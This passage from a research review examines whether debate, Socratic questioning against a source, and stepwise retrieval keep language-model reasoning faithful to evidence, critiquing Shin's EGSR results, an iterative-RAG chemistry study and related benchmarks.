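The approach has a size limit, because a note can hold one sentence about compound K but not fifty papers. In Kwon's tests, recovery declined once the source outgrew the note, and the model had no warning unless the note recorded whether it was complete. Searching for the source when the question was asked was not an adequate substitute in these tests, because of failures in retrieval rather than storage.

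Pitre and colleagues compared groups of agents that differed only in whether they could retrieve text. All the groups answered the same questions, which required linking several facts. Retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. These results support giving models access to evidence in general. But the groups without retrieval had never seen the evidence, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a group would regain by returning to a source it had already read.

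Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false version of a news story and put it in a discussion with agents that held true facts. After three rounds, 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the false information. The same model, GPT-4.1, recognized every false story when it was given the complete article and asked to check it. Checking a story is a different task from discussing an issue, so having the article may not explain the whole difference. Wan and colleagues suggest shared evidence ledgers as a remedy, but they did not test whether showing the facts again would have preserved them.

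Keeping the transcript can help too. On one of Ji's benchmarks, a panel was right 83.6% of the time when it could see the full history of the previous round and 78.8% when it couldn't. This comparison used the same model throughout, unlike the comparison with the single judge.

A complete record is most useful when someone needs to check where a memory came from. Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories whose writers had attached passages as support. The attached passages were not enough to support 43% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. Searching the rest of the conversation found enough support for about 60% of these. If the agent had kept only the attached passages, a strict checker would have rejected many sound memories.

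The same record was much less effective at keeping false memories out. Gemma accepted 67% of the unsupported memories with only the attached passages and 77% with the wider history. The rate rose from 83% to 90% for Llama 3.3 70B and fell only from 85% to 81% for Qwen. A controlled test suggests this is because models tend to accept a false memory when several passages each make part of it plausible. They did so in 65% to 88% of cases, but in at most 10% when irrelevant passages replaced the plausible ones. For example, a record that mentions both a successful study in mice and a planned trial in people could lend support to a claim that neither passage makes.

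Asking for a more thorough check can cause the opposite error, in which models reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and had models verify four additional details, all of them true. Qwen's acceptance rate barely changed, but Llama's fell from 97% to 36% and Gemma's from 93% to 3%.

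## Does Socratic questioning against the source keep reasoning faithful?

Checking more details made some models reject true memories, so it matters which questions a protocol includes and what text a model has when it answers them. In Socratic questioning, a model examines a piece of reasoning through short, specific questions, such as "Which animals did the study use?" In Shin's protocol, EGSR, the answers come from passages of the source. In his main test, the evidence supported EGSR's reasoning much better than it supported reasoning from debates. But a single direct answer was slightly better supported than EGSR's reasoning and was right more often. The test also doesn't show that returning to the source caused the improvement over debate, because two questioning methods that never returned to it achieved most of the same improvement.

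### Socratic questioning before EGSR

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, had ChatGPT answer a question and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating was medium or low, the model wrote simpler sub-questions and answered each one in the same way, splitting it again if necessary. It then turned the answers into short statements, called hints, and tried the original question again with the hints provided. Across problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, accuracy averaged 50.7%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary chain of thought.

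The method generates sub-questions only when the model is not confident in its answer. Qi and colleagues found that ChatGPT was overconfident and so seldom generated them. A model confident that high doses of compound K lower blood pressure would never generate a question about the species. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose when the model could make more attempts at a question, but fell when it could split sub-questions more deeply, possibly because the deeper questions brought in irrelevant material.

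Shin's claim that earlier Socratic methods all work within the model's own knowledge is only partly true of this one. It does no searching, but if a question comes with a passage, every call includes it. Qi and colleagues also built a version for questions about pictures, which ChatGPT could not see. An image-captioning model described the picture separately for each question, because a general caption might omit the detail needed to answer it. This is an early case of returning to a source between steps. On three benchmarks, this version scored 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points higher than a method that used general captions, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

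In *SSR*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) question reasoning that a model has already written. Their method, Socratic Self-Refine, splits the reasoning into pairs of sub-questions and sub-answers. The model solves each sub-question again several times, given the original problem and the preceding steps, and another model call rates how well the new answers agree with the old one. For the step with the least agreement, the model adopts the most common new answer and rewrites the solution around it.

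Their example asks for the distance from the origin to a point (x, y) with x + y = 13 and xy = 24. A model correctly writes x² − 13x + 24 = 0 but factors the left side as (x − 3)(x − 8), which is wrong because 3 and 8 add to 11, not 13. When it repeats the step, it produces several different factorings, which exposes the error. The left side has no whole-number factoring, but the problem can be solved without one. Since x² + y² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, the distance is 11.

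GPT-5 mini solved 62.0% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, with the best version of Socratic Self-Refine. It solved 37.0% with chain of thought and 53.7% with a general instruction to criticise and revise. The larger GPT-5 gained less on 915 harder mathematics questions, scoring 29.6% with Socratic Self-Refine and 28.0% with chain of thought. The general instruction lowered its score to 26.6%.

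A mathematics problem contains everything its solution depends on, and the model sees the problem each time it repeats a step. Repeating a step can therefore help the model use that information, even though it adds none. But if a model repeatedly answered "Which species did the study use?" without seeing the abstract on compound K, it might guess "people" every time, and the method would treat that step as reliable. Shi and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and logic, and they leave open whether it works in less structured domains.

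### EGSR, step by step

EGSR divides the work among three roles, which calls to a language model can fill. A Debater writes the initial reasoning from the claim and the evidence. A Questioner looks for weak points in it, and a Checker tests them against the evidence. In the most detailed of Shin's descriptions, which is in an appendix, the protocol then runs for up to three iterations:

1. The Questioner writes one question, working through a list of six types.
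2. A search returns the five passages that best match the question.
3. A model answers the question from those passages alone, without seeing the claim or any earlier reasoning.
4. The system scores whether the passages contain enough evidence.
5. The system updates its verdict on the claim and decides whether to stop.

Suppose the starting text is the models' round 3 conclusion that the claim stands because high doses of compound K lower blood pressure. The questions below are invented examples of the six types.

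| Type of question | Example | What the abstract's main sentence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Whose blood pressure did the study measure? | That of mice |
| Probing an assumption | Did the effect appear at ordinary doses? | A result at high doses only |
| Demanding evidence | Which result shows a fall in blood pressure? | The whole sentence |
| Seeking a counter-example | Did any group show no fall? | Nothing |
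| Exploring an implication | Does the result extend to people? | Nothing beyond mice |
| Evaluating the inquiry | Can these passages settle the general claim? | Grounds for saying no |

Shin calls the third step Hypothesis-Free Socratic Verification. A model that doesn't know the claim is less able to slant its answer towards it. This is a sensible precaution, but the Questioner does know the claim and can reveal it through the wording of its questions. For example, "Did compound K lower blood pressure?" suggests the answer "yes". Asking "What did the study find, and in which subjects?" instead would elicit both qualifiers.

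EGSR stops when two of three conditions are met: the sufficiency score reaches 0.75, the verdict is stable, or the gap in confidence exceeds 0.20. This can happen while an important detail is still missing. For example, if the first question about compound K concerns the dose, the passages answer it fully, and the verdict may remain "supported" with high confidence. EGSR would then stop without asking about the species.

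The limit of three iterations also means that each claim gets at most three of the six types of question. If every run starts at the top of the list, the last three types are never used.

### Three descriptions of one protocol

Shin's main text and his pseudocode describe EGSR differently from the steps above.

| | Main text | Pseudocode | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | Several | Several | One |
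| Source of the answers | The Checker, after consulting the evidence | The Debater | A model that sees only retrieved passages |
| Check | The Checker decides whether its answer confirms the reasoning | An entailment model compares each answer with the evidence | A score for the sufficiency of the evidence |
| Effect on the reasoning | Adds checked answers and removes or qualifies unsupported claims | Unspecified | Updates the verdict |
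| Stopping rule | The answers pass a threshold | Every answer passes a threshold | Two of three conditions |

These differences affect how much evidence returns to the model. In the detailed version, the model that writes the answer receives the text of the passages, so it can see a qualifier such as "in mice". In the pseudocode, the Debater could answer from memory, and the evidence might enter only through the check. A pass or a fail conveys at most one bit about the evidence, and the Debater would not learn from a fail which species to write.

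The main experiment probably used the detailed version, because the description of that version includes figures on how often runs stopped early. But in his list of limitations, Shin describes feeding retrieved evidence into the verification step as future work, and the detailed version already does this. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check his code to determine which version he used.

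### The test on scientific claims

Shin ran 16 protocols with GPT-4o on the same 300 SciFact claims, for 4,800 trials in total. The table shows nine of the protocols. SFS is the average support for the statements in a text, from 0 to 1.

| Protocol | Accuracy | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (zero-shot) | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Answer after retrieval | 48.1% | 0.301 |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1% | 0.213 |
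| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| DebateCV | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate with majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Internal Socratic | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Socratic Self-Refine | 21.1% | 0.333 |
| EGSR | 48.2% | 0.343 |

Despite its name, SocraSynth is a five-round debate. DebateCV is also a debate, which Shin calls a "conformity-vote" variant. In Internal Socratic, his closed counterpart to EGSR, the model questions itself without going back to the evidence.

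He treats DebateCV as the clearest case of what he calls the Debate Trap, because it kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy but lost 43% of its SFS. He writes that EGSR "recovers" 98% of the SFS, but this is a recovery only in comparison with debate. EGSR kept 82% of the direct answer's accuracy, less than DebateCV did, and a single direct answer from GPT-4o scored higher than EGSR on both measures.

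The SFS result changed little when Shin varied the protocol. Versions that asked questions in parallel or gave the Checker's role to a small language model scored 0.337 and 0.338. When he added adversarial passages to the evidence, the score fell only to 0.324. He also repeated five of the protocols with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EGSR scored 0.331 and the majority vote 0.011, so the contrast between them is not unique to GPT-4o. The comparison with a direct answer is less clear for Claude because Shin gives no separate baseline for it. He reports EGSR's score as 95% of the baseline, but that percentage fits GPT-4o's baseline of 0.349.

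EGSR's average confidence was closer to its accuracy than the other protocols' was, an advantage he doesn't emphasise. The direct answer's average confidence was 79%, which was 21 percentage points above its accuracy. The gap was 32 points for the majority vote and only 5 for EGSR. This suggests that answering from passages made the system less overconfident. But these averages don't show whether EGSR was more confident on the claims it got right, which a reader would need to know to decide which verdicts to trust.

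### Most of debate's deficit was there from the start

If debate loses evidence as the theory predicts, SFS should fall from one round to the next. In the SocraSynth debates with GPT-4o, it fell from 0.156 in round 1 to 0.125 in round 4, then rose slightly to 0.131 in round 5. The largest drop, 0.024, came between the first two rounds. With Claude, the score fell from 0.172 in round 1 to 0.133 in round 3. Shin presents these figures as confirmation of his Theorem 1, although the theorem doesn't apply to SFS.

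Most of the gap already existed in round 1, when GPT-4o's debaters scored 0.193 below its direct answers. The next three rounds widened it by only 0.031. Shin says the agents first exchanged arguments between rounds 1 and 2, so repeated processing cannot explain the low starting score. The debate prompts are a more likely cause. He notes that they encourage agents to win, and an agent trying to win may add arguments that the abstract doesn't contain.

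This comparison is only approximate, because SocraSynth's overall score of 0.213 is higher than its score in any single round. The overall figure presumably comes from a different text, such as a closing summary.

Shin also plots a rise in EGSR's SFS from round to round. But about 90% of EGSR runs stopped after one iteration, so unless he carried their scores forward into later rounds, the later points cover only the small group of claims that were hard to settle.

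### What caused the improvement over debate?

EGSR scored 0.130 higher than SocraSynth on SFS. Internal Socratic, which doesn't return to the evidence, achieved about 73% of that gain, scoring 0.095 higher than SocraSynth. Socratic Self-Refine, which is also closed, achieved 92% of it. Questioning alone doesn't guarantee a high score, because a Socratic version of chain of thought reached only 0.221. The details of the prompts evidently mattered a lot, and the difference of 0.035 between EGSR and Internal Socratic is small compared with the spread among the other Socratic methods.

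Shin preregistered the comparison between EGSR and Internal Socratic as his test of external evidence. The difference was statistically clear (p < 0.001), and he concludes that closed structure, rather than the debate format, is decisive. Elsewhere in the paper he attributes the same difference to framing, because EGSR asks a model to evaluate statements while Internal Socratic has it converse with itself. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because it changed the framing and the access to evidence together.

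The case for EGSR is stronger on accuracy, where it was right 13 percentage points more often than Internal Socratic and 27 points more often than Socratic Self-Refine. Access to passages may well have helped the model reach a verdict even if it did little for the support score. However, the closed methods did so badly that something else may have gone wrong. SciFact normally has three verdicts, so random guessing would get about 33% right, but Socratic Self-Refine got 21%. It may have produced verdicts in the wrong form or chosen one verdict far too often.

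Retrieval did little to help debate, which suggests that access to evidence isn't enough. Debate with retrieval scored 0.204, slightly below SocraSynth, and its accuracy was only about a point higher. Shin's description doesn't make clear whether the search ran in every round or only at the start. If it ran in every round, an open system did no better than a closed one, but if it ran only once, the result has little bearing on re-injection.

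Another complication is that EGSR searched SciFact's whole collection of abstracts, so a question about compound K could retrieve a different study. That might be useful, but it means EGSR was looking for new evidence as well as returning to the old.

Early stopping also leaves the theory's main prediction almost untested. Theorem 2 concerns evidence that accumulates over rounds, but nine out of ten EGSR runs went back to the evidence only once, so the experiment mostly tests one extra consultation. If the same rate applied to the 300 SciFact claims, only about 30 had a second iteration.

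The scoring may favour EGSR too. In the pseudocode, an entailment model checks whether the evidence implies each answer, and SFS applies the same kind of check to each statement in the final text. Filtering answers with one half of SFS should raise the SFS score, even where SFS is wrong, as it can be when a qualifier is dropped. The detailed version of EGSR avoids this overlap, but answers written only from retrieved passages tend to reuse their wording, which raises the similarity half of SFS. Even with these possible advantages, EGSR did not score higher than the direct answer.

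### Did the direct answer have the evidence?

How to interpret that last comparison depends on whether GPT-4o had the abstract in its prompt when it answered directly. Shin doesn't state this explicitly in the paper and puts the prompts in supplementary files. The best clue is the share of supplied passages cited under each protocol, which was 62% for the direct answer, 61% for EGSR and 50% for SocraSynth. A model can't deliberately cite a passage it hasn't seen, so GPT-4o probably had the evidence when it answered directly. This clue would be weaker if a program counted a passage as cited whenever the text resembled it, and Shin's definition doesn't specify how he detected citations.

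If the direct prompt included the abstract, reading the abstract once gave the same support as EGSR's questions and searches, with accuracy about 11 percentage points higher. This would also explain why the retrieval condition did worse, since a search can miss the abstract that the direct prompt already contains.

If the direct answer did not have the evidence, then SFS gave 0.349 to text that GPT-4o wrote from memory, and the score cannot show that reasoning depends on the source. A model could get such a score by restating the claim, because the abstract implies every claim whose correct verdict is "supported". EGSR would still have no advantage over a single pass, and the SFS column would be much harder to interpret.

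### The second data set

Shin repeated all 16 protocols on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. He chose FEVER partly to test whether the Debate Trap was specific to SciFact, and he concludes that it also occurs on FEVER.

The difference between SocraSynth and the direct answer nearly disappeared on FEVER. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), it was −1.12 on SciFact and −0.09 on FEVER, about a twelfth of the size. The FEVER result is still statistically significant (p = 0.0003) because the sample is large. The majority vote again scored almost zero, as any bare verdict would.

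The FEVER run did not test EGSR as an open system because, to keep costs comparable, Shin had the same model generate the evidence that EGSR consulted. For compound K, this would mean asking a model to write an abstract from memory and checking its reasoning against that abstract. If the model failed to recall the mice while reasoning, its invented abstract would probably omit them too. Shin acknowledges that this version is closer to Socratic self-questioning, and that the run did not reproduce EGSR's advantages over SocraSynth and Internal Socratic.

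Some of the reported figures also conflict:

- He writes that UDPO, a "unilateral" debate, repeated the majority vote's collapse to nearly zero. His table gives it an SFS of 0.207, which is typical of the other debates, and an accuracy of 16.5%.
- The confidence interval for the majority vote's fall in SFS runs from 0.193 to 0.222. The fall from the direct answer was 0.343, well outside that range. The interval would fit a comparison with SocraSynth, where the difference was 0.207.
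- His cost chart places EGSR at about $0.05 per claim, while his table lists a single direct answer at $1.12. A protocol with several calls can hardly cost so much less than one call. The EGSR figure is an estimate, and a note to the table puts the possible range at $0.05 to $2.

None of these affects the order of the main protocols. But the conflict over UDPO weakens his claim that two separate protocols eliminated reasoning, because in the table only the majority vote did.

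### Shin's defence of EGSR

Shin accepts that EGSR lowers accuracy. He had predicted that the version with a small language model would be at least as accurate as the direct answer, but reports that it was less accurate, at 50.4%. He argues that EGSR is meant to produce reasoning that people can defend when it is checked against the evidence, and that it is unsuitable if only the final answer matters. He also points out that unreliable evidence limits what the protocol can achieve.

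The distinction between good reasons and right answers is sound, but Shin's results don't show that EGSR is better on either count, because the direct answer's reasons were equally well supported. A better argument for EGSR would be the record it creates. If the system keeps its questions, passages and answers, someone checking the verdict on compound K can see that a search returned "in mice" and that an answer repeated it. A direct answer leaves no such record. Shin did not test whether the record helps people find errors, and SFS can't measure that.

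EGSR might also do better where a single reading isn't enough, as with a long report or a conclusion that has already passed through several models. SciFact abstracts are short enough for GPT-4o to read in full before answering, so there is little lost evidence for EGSR to restore.

### An experiment that would isolate re-injection

A cleaner test would start from text that is already missing information from its source. Researchers could use the paired abstracts suggested earlier for causal tests, one about mice and one about people, and begin both versions with the same text, which omits the species. They would write three questions in advance and use them for both versions. Each trial would run for exactly three rounds with the same model and a similar amount of text, and only the material accompanying the questions would vary.

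| Material supplied with the questions | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The abstract in all three rounds | Repeated re-injection |
| The abstract in round 1, then neutral text | A single return to the source |
| An unrelated abstract of the same length | Questioning and extra text without the evidence |
| The opening text again | Rereading the system's own output |

As in those tests, a reader would guess the species from the models' answers alone. In the last two conditions, nothing available to the model depends on the species, so the reader should be right 50% of the time. A higher rate would reveal a leak in the experiment.

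Comparing the first two conditions would show whether repetition helps. With the 10% error rate used earlier, going from one return to three would raise the reader's success rate from 90% to 97.2% if the errors were independent, but not at all if the model always made the same mistake. The comparison would have to run without EGSR's early-stopping rule, which would end most trials before the difference could appear.

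Half the trials should begin with an opening text that already names the right species. These trials would show how often questioning damages sound reasoning, as extra checks damaged it in Liu and Zhao's models. The researchers should also score the verdicts and have people compare each text's reasons with the abstract, without knowing which protocol produced the text. That would avoid judging EGSR by a measure that resembles its own check.

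A final condition would give a fresh copy of the model the abstract and the claim, with no questions or earlier reasoning, and allow it as many tokens as the three rounds used. Shin's results suggest this condition would be hard to outperform on short abstracts. Repeating the comparison with longer sources would show at what length, if any, the questions begin to help the model recover details it misses in a single reading.

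## Is it better to retrieve at each step or to supply all the evidence at the start?

The experiment proposed above assumes that someone has found the right abstract. Often nobody has, and if a later search depends on an earlier answer, the system has to retrieve in steps. The choice is much closer when the right passages are available from the start. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that models answered nearly 12 percentage points more chemistry questions correctly with stepwise retrieval than with a prompt containing all the ideal passages. But telling three of the models to reason step by step through those passages removed about four-fifths of the difference.

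### The stepwise loop

In stepwise retrieval, a model reasons about what it knows, writes a query for what is missing, reads the results, updates its working answer, and decides whether to search again. *R²-Searcher* (2026) formalizes this as choosing to think, search or answer based on all the text accumulated so far.

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with GPT-5.4, in which the question is what room an author credited, in the introduction to a bestselling book, with getting them to start writing it. The question doesn't name the author or the book, but it mentions that the author was the oldest of three children, worked as a reporter for a few years, and taught on both coasts of the United States.

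The model searched on these clues until it found Betty Friedan, then opened biographies that confirmed the match. It could write the query "Betty Friedan introduction room made me start to write this book" only after identifying her. The search returned a sentence from a history of the New York Public Library that was cut off before the room's name. The model opened that document and found the name, the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

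The query with Friedan's name found new evidence, but when the system opened the library's history, it returned to a source it had already found. For compound K, it would look for new evidence by searching for a trial in people, and return to an earlier source by rereading the abstract to check the species.

The Friedan question comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 830 hard questions and about 100,000 web documents. The paper also measures how well a single search works when the whole question is the query. The best of five search methods returned 14.5% of the supporting documents in its top five results and 47.7% in its top 100. For questions like these, one search at the start will usually miss something essential.

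### From ReAct to models trained to search

ReAct (2022) had a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. IRCoT (2022) applied the idea to questions that require several linked facts. It used each new sentence of reasoning as the next query so that retrieved evidence could support the intermediate steps, as *SAAS* (2026) explains. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to produce special markers that indicate when to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, and when to verify or revise.

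Search-R1 (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search and what to search for. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model writes a query in the middle of its reasoning, a program inserts the results, and the model continues. Training rewards the model for a correct final answer, even if its reasoning doesn't rely on the retrieved text. *SAAS* adds that rewarding only outcomes can lead models to search more than they need to.

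Search models have improved quickly. In 2025, a version of Search-R1 with 32 billion parameters answered 10.4% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5, using the same search method, answered 70.1% with about 22. By November 2026, GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% with the system that Vuong and colleagues built.

Models often base their queries on their own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from something the model had produced, not from retrieved text. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

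A model that already suspects the answer is Friedan can search efficiently by going straight to her biography. But such guesses make high scores weaker evidence that models can discover what they don't know. When the same researchers wrote questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the original BrowseComp benchmark, although human searchers needed similar effort for both.

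### The chemistry study

Astaraki and colleagues used 1,186 questions based on chemistry preprints, the chemical database PubChem and Wikipedia. Each question requires between one and four linked facts. They tested eleven model set-ups from 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, with and without extended reasoning. Each answered the questions under three conditions:

- No context: the model answered from memory.
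- Gold context: the prompt contained all the paragraphs from which the question had been written, and nothing else.
- Iterative retrieval: the system searched up to five times, starting with the original question. After each search, the model either finished or wrote a partial answer and a new query.

In the iterative condition, the model saw the ten latest passages and up to two of the best passages from each earlier search.

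| Model | No context | Gold context | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% |

All eleven models did better with iterative retrieval than with the gold context. The average gain was 15.4 points for those without built-in reasoning and 9.7 for reasoning models. The number of questions that every model got wrong fell from 73 to 21.

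Some models also failed with iterative retrieval on questions they had answered correctly with the gold context. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only through iterative retrieval but lost about 11% in this way, so its net gain was small.

The result is consistent with the data processing inequality. The gold context contained only the paragraphs needed for each question, but the iterative system could search the whole collection, where other passages may state the same facts more clearly. Even without extra facts, more processing can make existing information easier to use.

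### Timing, extra reasoning or smaller questions?

In the gold-context condition, the models received the evidence but no instruction to reason about it. GPT-4o averaged 10 tokens per answer there, compared with 449 in the iterative condition. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three set-ups the same gold paragraphs with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Gold context | Gold context with reasoning | Iterative retrieval |
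|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction closed 78% to 85% of the gap, leaving iterative retrieval 3 to 4 points ahead. The paper emphasises this remaining lead, but for these models most of iterative retrieval's advantage came from working through the evidence before answering.

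Longer answers cannot explain all of the remainder. The standard version of Claude wrote fewer tokens with iterative retrieval than with the gold context and reasoning (715 compared with 910) but was still more accurate. The experiment changed the timing of the evidence, the separate model calls, the smaller questions and the additional passages together, so the remaining points could come from any of them. Giving a model the gold paragraphs one at a time would help isolate the effect of timing. Asking it the same sub-questions with all the gold paragraphs in view would test the effect of splitting the question.

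Astaraki and colleagues suggest that iterative retrieval helps by keeping the model's attention on a small amount of text, but their figures make this doubtful. Even a question with four linked facts typically came with only about 750 tokens of gold evidence. The first iterative search alone returned roughly four times as much, about 2,900 tokens in ten passages of up to 220 words each. The questions rescued by iteration were also not concentrated among those with the longest gold contexts.

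Spreading information over several turns can also hurt performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance fell by 39% on average when models received instructions in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when the pieces arrived together in one message, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions was not the main problem. The models had no control over which piece came next, whereas in a retrieval loop the model's queries determine what it receives. That may be why the loop helps, though neither study tests this directly.

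Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did much better when it was given all the evidence at the start. It answered 93.5% of their questions correctly with all the supporting documents in its prompt. When it had to search, it answered 14.6% correctly with a keyword search and 35.4% with the strongest search method. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the searches showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting the model open full documents raised the 35.4% to 43.6%.

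The main difficulty was finding the evidence: GPT-4.1's searches with the strongest method retrieved only 37% of the supporting documents. But in the chemistry study, the system missed a necessary fact in only about 16% of runs. Stepwise retrieval can compete with supplying the ideal documents at the start if its searches usually succeed. Real systems rarely have those documents in advance, so their realistic alternative is a single search, which would have missed most of the evidence in Chen and colleagues' collection.

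### How the chemistry system failed

Astaraki and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in each run. The table covers questions that a model could not answer from memory.

| Failure | What happened | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | No search found one of the necessary facts | 77.9% | 49.2% |
| Distractor latch | The searches settled on a similar but wrong chemical family | 84.8% | 30.9% |
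| Stopping too early | The model answered before it had enough evidence | 74.2% | 61.5% |

These differences are correlations, and a difficult question could cause both the failure and the wrong answer. Searching for too long wasted tokens but reduced accuracy only slightly, to 73.2% in those runs.

The most common problem, accounting for 87.3% of wrong answers, was "composition failure", in which the system retrieved the right answer but the model did not give it. In one case, the retrieved text named the field as "uranium chemistry", but the model answered "actinide chemistry", a broader field. Another search would not help much here. Rereading the passage might, but the study did not test that separately.

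Correct answers could also hide gaps in the retrieved evidence. One question depended on a chain of three facts, and the system retrieved nothing about the middle one. The model still answered correctly, probably from memory. This counts as a success when measuring accuracy, even though the retrieved evidence does not support the chain of reasoning.

GPT-5 was especially likely to stop searching before it had full support for its answer. Among the multi-step questions it could answer from memory, it stopped after the first search with incomplete evidence in 31.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning never did this. Stopping early saves time for someone who only wants the answer, but it leaves out evidence that someone else would need to trace the answer to a source.

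### Returning to sources already found

In Vuong and colleagues' system, searches returned short snippets, and a separate tool let the model open any document from an earlier search at the passage most relevant to its current goal. The system also replaced repeated snippets with brief references. Together, these two features raised the accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search model, from 70.8% to 80.1% on BrowseComp-Plus.

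The features were not tested separately, so the value of returning to sources is uncertain. Returning to a source may also show the model text it has never seen. The snippet about Friedan did not include the name of the room, so opening the document gave the model new information from a source it had already found. This differs from showing the compound K abstract again to a model that has already read all of it.

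In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the model's reasoning and its five most recent sets of results, but replaced earlier results with placeholders. The model could reopen any hidden page, though it rarely did.

Hiding old results raised the accuracy of one mid-sized Qwen model on BrowseComp-Plus from 62.9% to 74.6%. That model also made about 54 more tool calls per question, so it may have benefited from searching longer. Stronger systems gained little or lost accuracy. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.6% for Tongyi DeepResearch, and from 72.8% to 68.0% for GPT-OSS-120B on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

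So for a weaker model, keeping old evidence in the context can do more harm than good. But hiding results leaves the model with only its own notes on them. If a note omitted "in mice", the model would have to reopen the abstract to find the omission. The experiment measured only final answers, so it could not detect omissions like this.

### Checking a draft against a source

Some methods start with a finished draft and look for mistakes in it. RARR, from 2022, writes questions about the draft's claims, searches the web for answers, and edits the parts that conflict with what it finds. It also keeps the passages it used, so a reader can check the result. Chain-of-Verification, from 2023, also writes questions about a draft and revises it using the answers, but in its original form the same model answers the questions without consulting an outside source.

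For the draft "high doses of compound K lower blood pressure", both methods might generate a question about which species the study used. RARR could find the abstract and restore "in mice". Chain-of-Verification could expose an inconsistency in what the model has learned, but it could not recover the species if the model had never learned it.

Newer methods combine checking with further searches. FAIR-RAG (Astaraki et al., 2025) lists the findings that a question requires, identifies which ones the evidence lacks, and searches for those before answering. It checks whether the evidence is complete instead of correcting a finished draft. EGSR also combines checking with searching when it uses retrieved passages to answer questions about a draft.

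Han, Ma and colleagues tested self-revision with and without outside evidence in *Beyond Detection*. GPT-4o judged whether news items and online claims were true, criticised its own answer and revised it. Adding retrieved evidence raised its accuracy by 1.9, 1.4 and 4.4 percentage points on three data sets. These gains are modest and cover only the verdicts, so the quality of the revised reasons remains unknown.

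### ED2D: retrieval during a debate

Han and colleagues also added retrieval to an existing debate system, D2D, and called the result ED2D. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents debate whether a claim is true, and a panel of judge agents scores them. The debate has five stages: opening statements, rebuttals, free debate, closing statements and judgment. A program summarizes the earlier discussion as the debate proceeds.

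ED2D retrieves evidence during the free debate. A model picks up to five names or concepts from the original claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. The debaters can then use the passages in their arguments. Because the search terms come from the claim, the system does not search for evidence that the debate has shown to be missing. The free debate lasts one round by default, so ED2D adds new evidence partway through a debate but does not do so repeatedly.

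| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct answer | 67.1% | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Single direct answer with evidence | 74.3% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| D2D, without retrieval | 82.2% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| ED2D, with retrieval | 83.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |

Retrieval improved the debate by 1.4 to 3.8 points, compared with 7.0 to 9.4 points for a single direct answer. Debate without evidence was more accurate than a direct answer with evidence, so debate may have corrected some of the same errors as retrieval. The largest gains for both methods were on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed after GPT-4o's training data ended. This makes sense if retrieval supplies facts that the model doesn't know. But 3.8 points on Snopes25 is only 17 claims, and the paper gives no margin of error.

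The improvement is more encouraging than Shin's result for debate with retrieval, where accuracy rose by about one point. But Han and colleagues did not measure how well the evidence supported the debaters' arguments, so their experiment cannot show whether retrieval made the reasoning more faithful.

A study with 200 people tested how ED2D's explanations affected readers. When ED2D correctly identified false claims, readers who saw its explanation judged 80.4% of those claims correctly, compared with 63.6% for readers who saw no explanation. Articles by Snopes's professional fact-checkers raised the figure to 85.6%.

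When ED2D wrongly called false claims true, its explanations lowered readers' accuracy from 59.6% to 42.0%. Readers who saw only the Snopes article were right 81.2% of the time, but adding ED2D's mistaken explanation lowered this to 68.0%. Everyone who saw an ED2D explanation could read the full debate and the retrieved passages, but many still accepted the wrong verdict.

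## Why show a model evidence that is already in its context?

A model can stop using evidence it can still read, much as many of ED2D's human readers accepted a wrong verdict with the retrieved passages in front of them. Showing the evidence again helps somewhat. Replaying an image during reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points in one set of experiments, and repeating a user's instructions at the end of a conversation recovered about half the accuracy models had lost. Training a model to keep using the image worked better than replaying it.

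If the abstract on compound K is still in the prompt, a second copy adds no information, so any improvement must come from making the same information easier for the model to use.

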